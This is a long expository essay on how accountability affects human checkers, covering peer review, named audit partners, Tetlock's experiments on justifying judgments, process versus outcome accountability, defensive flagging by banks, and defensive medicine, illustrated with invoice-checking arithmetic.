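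Publishing reports without requiring names seems to put fewer people off. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, studied 18,525 reviews from before and during a pilot at Elsevier and found that publishing the reports did not significantly reduce willingness to review. An organisation that wants outsiders to see how carefully it checks could therefore publish the reasoning behind its decisions without naming the checkers.

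### Penalties for negligent conference reviewers

Conferences on artificial intelligence have tried a harsher remedy. Many require authors to review other people's submissions, so the organisers can punish a negligent reviewer by rejecting that reviewer's own paper. In 2025 the organisers of CVPR, a large computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers that they would otherwise have accepted, because an author of each had been a grossly irresponsible reviewer who either abandoned reviews or submitted extremely poor ones.

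A penalty like this requires the organisers to know who wrote each review, but nobody else needs to know. It resembles the personal penalty D in the extended version of Cheng's model, because the negligent reviewer is penalised even if the other reviewers assess the paper well. It also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong, although that gives them a reason to ask whether their colleague has finished reviewing.

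The number of rejections shows that the organisers were willing to carry out the threat, but we can't tell whether other reviewers became more careful without comparing them with reviewers who faced no penalty. The threat should work best against missing reviews and one-line reviews, because anyone can recognise those. A reviewer who skims a paper and writes three polite paragraphs about it is much harder to catch, and so has little reason to worry about the penalty.

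### Naming the auditor

Public naming has also been tested in auditing, where more money is at stake. A partner at the audit firm, called the engagement partner, leads the check of a company's accounts. For a long time, British and American audit reports usually carried only the firm's name. Since 2009, the engagement partner on a British company's audit has had to sign the report personally. Since 2017, American firms have had to name the partner in a form that the audit regulator makes public, though the partner need not sign the report.

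Researchers can't directly observe how carefully an audit partner works, so they look for evidence in the company's accounts. One measure is abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates and that its business doesn't readily explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers have made the results look better than they were and that the auditor has let them.

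Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that after Britain's signature rule took effect, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies reported profits that just met a target. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and charged higher fees. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared changes at companies affected by the American rule with changes in comparison groups and found little evidence that audits had improved.

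The results may differ for several reasons. The British rule arrived during the financial crisis, when auditors had more to worry about and companies had different profits to report, so some of the change might have happened without signatures. Signing may also feel more personal than having one's firm fill in a form. American partners were already answerable to their firms and to a regulator that inspects individual audits, so publishing their names gave the people with power over them no new information. This last explanation resembles the one for signed peer review, but is incomplete because British regulators also inspected audits before 2009.

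The British results don't all point to greater care, either. More qualified reports could mean that partners found more problems, or that they needed less evidence before recording a reservation. Higher fees could pay for more work or for more personal risk. The fall in abnormal accruals is better evidence of improvement, since it suggests that the accounts themselves changed. The British study gives some reason to think that a personal signature can help, but it doesn't justify expecting the same from adding names to a public register.

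### Whether one owner lets everybody else relax

Both audit rules name the partner who leads the work but not the second partner, who reviews the audit before the firm issues its report. This raises the objection that naming one owner for any check gives everyone else an excuse to look less closely.

Cheng's model supports the objection. A second accountant's care makes a difference only when the owner misses something. If ownership lowers the owner's miss rate from 40% to 20%, it also halves what the second accountant gains by being careful.

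But the pair may still do better overall. Two accountants who have each slipped to 60% catch 84% of false invoices between them. Suppose the office makes one of them the owner, whose catch rate rises to 80%, and the other's falls to b. Together they catch

1 − 0.20 × (1 − b).

If the owner catches 80% of errors and the second accountant catches 40%, together they catch 88%, up from 84% without an owner. The pair would do worse than before only if the second accountant's rate fell below 20%. The main risk is naming an owner whom nobody ever evaluates. If the owner's rate then stays at 60% and the other accountant still relaxes to 40%, the pair catches 76%, which is less than one careful person would catch alone.

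No trial has measured this directly, but the Meta experiments offer some indirect evidence. In the five-week trial, the number of people who commented on a risky change rose by only 5.63%. If two people usually comment on a change, one more would be a 50% increase. Total viewing time rose by only 0.97%. So the extra reviewers did not simply add their work to everybody else's.

Some of the assigned reviewers would have reviewed the change anyway. Paraspatki and colleagues compared the original software's recommendations with past reviews and found that its first choice had taken part in 41% of them. Other assigned reviewers may have approved changes without commenting, or passed the review to someone else. The usual reviewers may also have done less because they saw that the software had appointed an expert. These totals can't distinguish between the explanations.

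The trial of the two selection methods is similarly ambiguous. The better-chosen reviewers commented more, but the total number of comments did not rise significantly, so they may have made comments that others would otherwise have made. However, total viewing time rose by 10.79%, which is hard to explain if everyone else had put in less effort. That increase could be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.04 and it was one of a dozen measures.

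One reply to the objection is to make each reviewer the owner of a distinct part. In the meta-analysis, loafing nearly disappeared when people's contributions were unique. At Meta, a single change often affects code that belongs to several teams, so the company could require one named person from each team to approve that team's part. Under the present rule, one acceptance is enough, so a reviewer who understands a third of a change can approve all of it.

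Strict division leaves only one person looking at each part, so the office could instead have both accountants read the whole invoice but make each responsible for different faults. Suppose half of false invoices have a wrong amount and half have an invented supplier. Each accountant is responsible for one kind, and catches 80% of that kind and 40% of the other. Together they catch 1 − 0.20 × 0.60, or 88%, of each kind. If each looked only for their own kind, they would catch 80%.

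Dividing a check can leave some faults without an owner. An invoice might have the right amount and a genuine supplier but duplicate one that another branch has already paid. Suppose that one false invoice in ten is like this, and each accountant catches 40% of them. The pair then catches about 86% of all false invoices. With strict division, neither accountant would look for duplicates, and they would catch 72%, less than one careful accountant would catch by checking everything. Before it divides a check, the office therefore needs to list the faults that fall between the parts and assign each one an owner.

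## Having to justify a judgment: timing, audience, process and outcome

Someone can be the named owner of a check without ever having to explain their judgment. Expecting to explain a judgment can change how people reason as well as how hard they try. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that the effect depends on when people learn they will have to explain themselves and what they know about the questioner. Some examine their own reasoning more closely, while others copy the questioner's opinion or put their effort into defending their own.

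### Three responses to a questioner

The psychologist Philip Tetlock explains these differences with the social contingency model, in which people want the approval of those they answer to and would rather not think harder than they need to. If they know what the audience believes and have not taken a position themselves, the easiest course is to adopt the audience's view. An accountant who knows that the finance director trusts a supplier can approve that supplier's invoices and expect no awkward questions.

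When people don't know the audience's view, they can't simply adopt it. They have to imagine what objections somebody might raise, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. An accountant who doesn't know whether they will be asked about the bank details or the delivery date has a reason to check both.

Once people have committed themselves, changing their minds can make them look weak or incompetent. They then spend most of their effort finding reasons why they were right, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) cites an experiment by Fox and Staw in which people who had backed a failing policy were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

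### Thinking before and after taking a stand

To test the model, Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. The experimenters told some participants that their answers were confidential and would go to researchers at another institution. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

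Some participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts about the issues before marking their opinions on seven-point scales. The rest marked the scales first and wrote afterwards.

Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed scored 1. One who thought some crimes deserved it, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3 for recognising two considerations. A score of 5 required connecting the considerations, for instance by supporting the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain. Nobody scored 7. The coders ignored which position participants took, so people on either side of an issue could score high or low.

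The table gives the average results. Higher opinion scores are more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, took a stand first | Opinion, wrote first | Opinion, took a stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants who wrote first and didn't know their audience's views had the most complex thoughts. Their average score of 2.05 was still well below 3, so accountability moved the typical participant only part of the way from a one-sided view to a two-sided one.

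Participants who knew the audience's views and wrote before taking a stand moved their opinions towards those views, by 0.69 points for the liberal audience and 0.43 for the conservative one. Those who took a stand first did not. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to adopt the audience's view almost automatically, whether or not they had time to think. Instead, the participants who shifted seem to have imagined how the other person saw the issue and been partly persuaded. This conformity is hard to spot, because an accountant who has talked themselves into trusting the director's favourite supplier will defend the decision sincerely. In an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock also described shifts that are only for show. He called them "elastic-band shifts", because people return to their old opinion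 as soon as the audience has gone.

Participants who took a stand before writing down their thoughts wrote simpler thoughts if they expected to justify their position. Taking a stand made no significant difference when participants had no audience, so the simpler thinking came from combining commitment with accountability. The accountable participants had known from the start that they would have to justify their opinions, so advance notice doesn't stop people from defending a position once they have taken it. These participants may have thought critically before marking the scales, but nobody recorded their thoughts at that point.

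There is no correct answer to whether the death penalty is right, so the experiment can't show that more complex thinking led to better judgments. Testing this requires a task in which people can make identifiable mistakes.

### When advance notice reduces mistakes

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which 72 people acted as jurors and read evidence for and against a murder suspect in varying orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. People who knew before reading that they would have to justify it did not show this bias, and they also remembered more of the evidence. Finding out only after reading did not remove the bias, so the benefit seems to come from reading the evidence more carefully.

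In 1987, Tetlock and Kim asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test and to say how confident they were. Participants who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and more realistic in their confidence. They had also thought about the test-takers in more complex ways, which partly explained both improvements. Stressing the importance of a judgment doesn't work as well, and Tetlock and colleagues note that it has made people more overconfident. A memo about how much checking matters therefore can't replace telling accountants that somebody may ask for their reasons.

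Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded from research like this that people are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify their judgment to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment, and not want a particular answer.

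An audience needs to be well informed because a poorly informed one is easy to satisfy with a good story. An accountant can satisfy a questioner who has never processed an invoice by saying "the paperwork was all in order", but has to look up the supplier's registration number if they expect a question about it.

The audience's legitimacy affects whether people take its questions seriously. Beck quotes a warning from the 1999 review that people who sense an illegitimate attempt to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or lose interest in the task. An accountant could react this way to questions from a sales manager who wants a customer's refund approved.

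People may sacrifice accuracy when the audience they answer to has other priorities. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### When having to justify a judgment makes it worse

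Accountability makes people put more effort into a judgment, but some errors don't come from a lack of effort. Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability leaves a bias unchanged when people would need special training to avoid it. This fits the medical journal trial in which reviewers who signed their reports still missed most of the planted errors. Accountability can also strengthen a bias if the mistaken answer is the easiest to justify, or if people make the mistake by using information they should ignore.

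*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) demonstrated this last problem with 160 students. In one task, participants predicted the grade average of a student, Robert. They were told that he studied either 31 hours a week or 3, and that the average grade at his university was about 3.0. Some also read details that other students had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month.

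Without the irrelevant details, accountable and unaccountable participants made similar predictions, which differed from 3.0 by an average of 0.62 and 0.58 points respectively. The details reduced the difference to 0.32 among unaccountable participants and to 0.11 among accountable ones, who had almost stopped using the one relevant fact. Many of them had tried hard to find meaning in the irrelevant details. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and would get poor grades.

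When the additional facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than unaccountable ones (0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67), so they weren't simply giving cautious answers near the middle of the scale. Accountability led people to use more of the information they were given, but it didn't help them judge which of it was useful. The results were similar in a second task, where participants estimated how likely a patient was to be a child abuser.

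Invoices contain many irrelevant details. Suppose a supplier's bank account has changed since the last payment, which is a strong sign of fraud, but the letterhead looks right and the covering email is friendly. An accountant preparing to discuss every detail might let the harmless ones outweigh the changed account. A questioner who expects a comment on every line of the form could therefore make the check worse.

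### How well the findings have held up

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but warned that the results don't always transfer to public administration. About 83% of the research came from laboratories and 73% used students, and the effects were consistently larger among students than among professionals. Most commonly, people took longer to decide, but as in the airport and code-review research, this may or may not mean they found more.

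Research in organisations has had more mixed results. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, discussed 57 empirical articles published since 1998 and concluded that the effects of accountability depend heavily on circumstances. They also stress that accountability is a state of mind, so a rule that requires people to explain themselves won't affect anyone who doesn't expect it to apply to them.

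*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports experiments that adapted Tetlock's murder case for professional regulators. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half of which suggested that its chief executive had mismanaged it. They couldn't take notes or look back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement and gave their reasons.

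Accountability had no effect in the first two samples, 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals. The researchers had put the notice about it among the other instructions, and discussions afterwards showed that some participants had missed or disregarded it. For the third sample, 85 judges and other legal professionals, they made it much clearer that participants might have to explain their judgment face to face to colleagues and professors in the same workshop. Those who expected this recalled significantly more of the evidence and made fewer factual mistakes, but they were no more likely to weigh pieces of evidence against each other in their written reasons. Because that kind of reasoning is the main evidence for pre-emptive self-criticism, the experiment supports the claim that accountability makes people read carefully better than it supports the whole model.

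Professional training had some of the same benefits. Almost half of the regulatory professionals made no factual mistakes, compared with 8% of the students. But the order of the evidence affected the professionals' judgments at least as much as the students'. This time participants gave too much weight to what they had read last, probably because they judged the case straight away, whereas Tetlock's participants had to wait.

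### Judging the method or the result

Process accountability means judging people on how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability means judging them on how the decision turned out. For example, a manager can ask an accountant how they checked an invoice, or only whether the verdict was right.

The early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked participants to judge other people's attitudes, and found that participants who had to justify their method gave better-calibrated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if the statements they call 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it gives people a reason to succeed but no guidance on how.

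Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, suspected that this advantage might not last when people have time to learn and conditions keep changing. They tested this as part of a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants estimated the probability of up to 137 world events, such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory or North Korea testing a long-range missile, and could revise their estimates until the answer was known.

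The researchers trained 1,850 forecasters in methods that had improved accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. They then randomly assigned each person to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of the two. Half of the process score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories. The other half came from independent forecasters, who rated each person's written explanations for usefulness and for how well they applied the training.

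The outcome score was the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities given to the two answers, and o is 1 for the answer that proved right and 0 for the other. Somebody who gave 75% to the right answer scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.5.

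The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The table's last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| Accountability | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Mixed | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

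Individual forecasters under process accountability were also slightly less accurate than those under outcome accountability. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the difference appeared on later ones. Individuals in the mixed group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

This may be partly because the outcome group received better feedback. Its members got an accuracy score whenever the answer to one of their questions became known, about three times a month. Members of the process group could see the answers too, but didn't receive detailed accuracy scores until the tournament ended. The outcome group also had an advantage because the researchers had told its members to maximise what the experiment measured.

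In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate. Good forecasters may use a method because it helps with a particular question, while forecasters scored on process may use it even when it doesn't. Similarly, accountants scored on how many documents they open might open some that don't help.

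Process accountability made forecasters better at explaining themselves. Other forecasters who read their explanations changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the outcome group and 9.9% for the mixed group. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. Better explanations are useful when two accountants discuss an invoice after checking it separately, because the one who noticed something has to convince the other.

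Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability in a separate part of the tournament. Forecasters without accountability scored 0.411, while those with outcome accountability scored 0.282. However, the two groups were not well matched, and the forecasters without accountability received no feedback, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from accountability.

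The preference for process accountability may depend on the task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments, including this one, and found no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability. Outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks (by 0.48 standard deviations), and process accountability on simple ones (by 0.96). But only three of the experiments involved simple tasks, and one of those was thinking up ideas for a new product, which many people would call complex. Results also varied widely within each category. The meta-analysis also lists identical participant numbers for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a mistake. Its exact figures are therefore less reliable than its general finding that neither kind of accountability always works best.

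### How people game each kind of accountability

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, considered the same choice for American intelligence analysts. They describe how analysts under process accountability can make a show of rigour by filling in the right sections of a report and praising each other's methods. The analysts then spend effort on impressing superiors that should go into understanding events.

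People can manipulate outcomes too. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, which hurt the company. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that analysts could raise their accuracy by predicting more easy events, or by reclassifying mistakes as almost right. An accountant could likewise volunteer to check items that are easy to get right, such as phone bills.

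Outcome accountability can also punish bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers describe this with a simple economic model in which a worker's output y depends on effort a and on chance e, and pay w consists of a salary s and a bonus at rate b:

y = a + e

w = s + b · y.

The more output depends on chance, the more workers prefer a fixed salary, which in the model means process accountability with b = 0. Chance also affects checking results. If each accountant receives only 10 false invoices in a quarter, one who catches 60% in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of catching eight or more, so a quarterly bonus would sometimes reward the wrong person.

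Neither process nor outcome accountability necessarily makes people better at telling faulty items from sound ones. Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless accountability changes how analysts process information, or what information they use, it can change only their mix of misses and false alarms. In that case, it shifts the criterion c but doesn't change sensitivity, d′.

Tetlock and Mellers recommend testing mixtures of process and outcome accountability. In their example from finance, a bank rewards traders for profit but limits the risks they may take, and a trader can lose their job for making too much money by breaking those limits. They also advise managers not to let process accountability seem like trust and outcome accountability like distrust. Otherwise, an office that starts counting missed invoices might offend the people it wants to help.

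A mixture of process and outcome accountability would suit most checking. Matching an invoice to an order is simple and changes little, so a manager can specify a good method and ask whether the accountant followed it. But fraudsters change their methods, and an accountant judged only on following an established procedure has little reason to look for new kinds of fraud. Outcomes are harder to judge in an office than in the forecasting tournament, where every question had a definite answer, because an office seldom learns whether an invoice it passed was false. It can get some of this information by seeding faults and recording whether the accountant catches them.

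### Questioning a checker

An office could apply these findings by telling accountants, before they open a batch, that somebody will ask them to explain some of their verdicts. A manager should say this in person, since regulators missed it when it was among written instructions. The office doesn't have to question every verdict, because, as Hall and colleagues note, people can feel accountable for an evaluation that never takes place if they believe it might. For an accountant who checks 50 invoices a day, one random question a day would cover 2% of them. But participants in the experiments usually expected to justify every judgment, so the office would have to find out whether such a small chance is enough.

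The accountant should write down the main reasons for and against passing an invoice before entering a verdict. Locking each verdict stops partners from copying each other, but it also commits the accountant to a position, which they may then start to defend. Notes written beforehand at least preserve the doubts they had at the time. Writing them for every invoice would take too long, so the office could require them only for invoices above a certain amount or when the supplier's details have changed.

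The questioner should know the work and have no stake in whether the company pays the invoice. Accountants must also be unable to predict the questioner's opinion. This is easy to arrange with a stranger in a laboratory but hard to keep up in an office, where after ten conversations an accountant will know that a certain colleague always worries about foreign suppliers. Several people could therefore take turns asking the questions. They should ask about invoices the accountant passed as well as those the accountant flagged, and do so before anybody knows whether the invoice was false. If the office questions accountants only about verdicts that proved wrong, the question amounts to an accusation, and the accountants will defend themselves.

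Good questions are about the evidence, such as "What did you compare the bank account with?" or "What would have made you flag this?" It may also help to ask which single fact mattered most, since people who expect to discuss everything tend to give weight to irrelevant details. The questioner should let the accountant change the verdict without penalty. Later, the office can give each accountant a summary of the seeded faults they caught and missed, which adds outcome accountability. Nobody has tested this whole procedure, so it would be sensible to try it with some accountants and compare their d′ with the others'.

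The findings may also not apply to two people who check the same item, because most of the experiments tested people who judged alone and had no partner to rely on. Chang and colleagues put some forecasters in teams, but team members could see one another's forecasts, unlike accountants who work blind. The control-room experiments give some reason for optimism, because people with a partner stayed careful if they expected individual feedback. Having to explain one's own verdict gives a person a similar stake. But if both accountants expect to face the questioner together, each may count on the other to have the answers, so the office should question them separately.

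Having to justify a judgment to an audience whose views are known could do more damage to a pair's checking than to one person's. If the finance director's trust in a supplier influences both accountants, they will tend to miss the same false invoices, so the second check will be less likely to catch what the first missed. A third accountant who also knows the director's opinion would probably miss them too.

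## When accountability produces defensive checking

People who expect blame for a mistake may look harder, but they may also check defensively, which means checking, flagging or documenting mainly to protect themselves from blame. Defensive checking is hard to spot because a frightened accountant and a careful one may flag the same invoice, even if only the careful one believes the flag is good for the company.

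Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), similarly define a defensive decision as one in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another because it is safer for the manager. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a "defensive component". The average was 2.5, and 80% of managers admitted to at least one.

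That average is only a rough guide. "Component" could include decisions in which self-protection played a small part, but people may be reluctant to admit to defensive decisions even in an anonymous survey. The managers were describing decisions of all kinds, such as whom to hire, so the survey doesn't show how often checkers act defensively.

Defensive checking takes at least six forms.

| Form | What the checker gains | What a manager might notice |
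|---|---|---|
| Flagging or escalating too much | Somebody else makes the decision | More flags, but a smaller share that reveal a fault |
| Documenting instead of examining | A record to produce if something goes wrong | Longer notes, but no more seeded faults found |
| Agreeing with the expected answer | No objections from anyone powerful | Verdicts that follow a superior's known views |
| Defending an earlier sign-off | No need to admit a mistake | People almost never reverse their own verdicts |
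| Refusing to sign | No name on a risky item | Difficult items that wait, or end up with colleagues |
| Hiding errors | No blame unless somebody else finds out | Few self-reported mistakes, though audits keep finding them |

### Why flagging can be the safer choice

Suppose an accountant thinks there is a chance q that an invoice is false. Passing a false invoice brings blame L, and flagging a sound one brings a smaller blame k, perhaps for delaying a payment. The expected blame is q · L for passing the invoice and (1 − q) · k for flagging it, so flagging is safer for the accountant when

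q > k / (k + L).

If a miss brings an accountant 99 times as much blame as a needless flag, the accountant has reason to flag any invoice with more than a 1% chance of being false. If paying a false invoice costs the company $950 and a needless investigation costs $50, the ratio is 19 to 1, and the company wants a flag only above 5%. Between 1% and 5%, the accountant flags invoices that the company would rather pay. For example, among 100 invoices that each have a 2% chance of being false, about 98 are sound. Investigating those costs about $4,900, while catching the two false ones saves $1,900.

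The same accountant may flag too few invoices if the office rarely discovers misses. If it discovers only one missed invoice in ten, the expected blame for a miss falls from 99 to 9.9 times the blame for a needless flag. The threshold for flagging then rises to about 9%, and the accountant passes invoices that the company would want to investigate. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to flag too much or too little, depending on which mistakes others notice.

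Individual accountability also lowers the threshold for flagging. Suppose that two accountants check every invoice, that all misses eventually come to light, and that nobody asks who missed a false invoice if the other accountant caught it. If one accountant catches 60% of the false invoices the other misses, the other faces blame for only 40% of their own misses, which puts their threshold at about 2.5%. Once the office logs each person's verdict, they face blame for every miss, and the threshold drops to 1%. The log gives the accountant a stronger reason to look, like the personal penalty D in the extended version of Cheng's model, but it also gives them a stronger reason to flag.

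If no one blames the accountant for needless flags, k is zero and the safest course is to flag every invoice. The accountant then has no reason to read them, because nothing in them could change the decision.

Extra flags are right, however, when a miss would be catastrophic. If missing a crack in a reactor does 9,999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the plant's owner should want a flag whenever the chance of a crack exceeds 0.01%, and an inspector who waits for 1% is not cautious enough. Tetlock and Mellers mention a view attributed to US Vice President Dick Cheney, that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. A manager therefore can't call someone defensive just because most of their flags prove needless, since 19 out of 20 borderline flags would prove needless even at the company's own threshold of 5%.

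### When banks report too much

Each flag also takes an investigator's time, so needless flags can make it harder to act on good ones. Takáts (2006) analysed this problem in American banking in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that passes the reports to law enforcement. The government fined banks for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting honest customers.

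In Takáts's model, a bank reports a transaction when the chance q that it is money laundering satisfies

q > c / (I · F),

where c is the cost of filing a report, I is the chance that investigators uncover laundering the bank didn't report, and F is the fine. For example, if a report costs $100, investigators uncover 1% of unreported laundering and the fine is $1 million, the threshold is 1%. Doubling the fine lowers it to 0.5%.

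A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so investigators must rely largely on the fact that the bank filed one. If the bank reports every transaction, they learn no more than if it had reported none. Takáts calls this dilution "crying wolf" and, to limit it, recommends that fines fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate such crimes more vigorously anyway, which raises I and lowers the bank's threshold even if the fine stays the same.

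American figures from the period fit the model. Fines rose steeply from 1996. The number of reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN worried that banks were filing reports to avoid scrutiny, whether or not the transactions were suspicious. Prosecutions could also have fallen because prosecutors had other priorities, so these figures are only weak evidence that the extra reports did harm.

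Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks inspected in 2012 or 2013 with banks that were not. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authorities followed up with action, from a reprimand to a request for a fine. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased. If the banks had only lowered their threshold for reporting, most of the extra reports should have been about transactions that looked barely suspicious. The increase in high-quality reports suggests that some banks also looked harder, or reported strong suspicions they had previously kept to themselves.

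The way the inspectors treated misses may have helped. When they found a suspicious transaction that a bank hadn't reported, they first asked the bank to explain why, and proposed a penalty only if the explanation was inadequate. A bank that had examined a transaction and had a good reason not to report it could therefore defend itself.

A different analysis of Italian data was less favourable. In 2009 Italy began asking banks to use more of their own judgment about risk, partly to reduce needless reports. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, concluded that needless reports probably increased over the next few years, while missed cases of laundering fell. They inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, because there is no record of the laundering that banks overlooked. Both changes would be expected if banks had lowered their threshold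 for reporting, so the reform may have affected their willingness to report more than the quality of their judgment.

### Doctors who fear lawsuits

Defensive checking closely resembles defensive medicine, on which researchers have better data. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) distinguishes "positive" defensive medicine, in which doctors provide unnecessary services to avoid accusations of doing too little, from "negative" defensive medicine, in which they avoid risky procedures. The counterparts in checking are raising needless flags and refusing to sign.

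Some of the strongest causal evidence comes from the US military, where some patients can't sue for malpractice. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes the research, by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber. Active-duty personnel can't sue over treatment on a military base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their dependents and retired personnel can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients' care on and off base, using the other patients to account for ordinary differences between the hospitals. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to places where they could sue.

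Using two methods, Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. For diagnostic tests, the difference was 22%. The records covered nearly 12 million people over a decade and showed no sign that these patients had worse outcomes. Frakes and Gruber nevertheless call the 5% figure "suggestive evidence". Active-duty patients are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to receive a salary, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. Doctors who were immune from lawsuits also still had superiors who could question their work, so the research doesn't show what would happen without any accountability.

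Accusations against individual doctors have similar effects. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021), in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, compared emergency doctors in Florida who faced an allegation with similar doctors who did not. After an allegation, doctors treated 9% fewer patients and spent 5% more on each. They treated all patients more intensively, even when the allegation concerned, for example, a pregnant patient. If they had been correcting a mistake, the extra care would be expected to go mainly to patients like the one who complained. The extra care was also not limited to services that other researchers consider valuable in an emergency department.

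Doctors in Florida reacted about as strongly to malpractice allegations that patients later dropped as to those that led to a payment. Most doctors have insurance and don't pay damages themselves, so they may be reacting to the anxiety, the lost time and the threat to their reputation. Accountants could therefore still be afraid of missing an invoice even if their office promised never to dock their pay for it.

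*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025), a study of doctors in a Chinese city, places the same emphasis on fear. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, but patients did no better. Even departments that the lawsuit didn't name became more defensive. Doctors reacted similarly whether their hospital won or lost, and much more strongly when somebody attacked a colleague. The effects faded within ten weeks, whereas the Florida doctors went on seeing fewer patients. This may be because the Florida research followed the doctors who faced allegations, while the Chinese research also included their colleagues.

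Another Chinese study suggests how an organisation might detect needless flags. Kim and Li (2024) found that a smaller share of MRI scans revealed a problem after litigation, mainly because doctors ordered more scans that turned out negative. An accounts office could calculate what share of each person's flags reveal a false invoice. A falling share could mean that people are flagging defensively or that the office has received fewer false invoices, so it would be a reason to look at what they are flagging. Unlike Fang and colleagues, Kim and Li found a stronger reaction at hospitals that lost in court, so it remains unclear how much the verdict matters.

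Changes in the law have given less consistent results. Many American states limit the damages that juries can award for pain and suffering. In their review of the research, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that these limits usually reduce the amount of care without harming patients, but that the evidence on diagnostic tests is mixed. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* reports that rates of the main imaging tests rose after states introduced limits. A limit on damages changes the size of an award more than the likelihood of an accusation. This may be why doctors' behaviour doesn't always change, but it wouldn't explain an increase in imaging.

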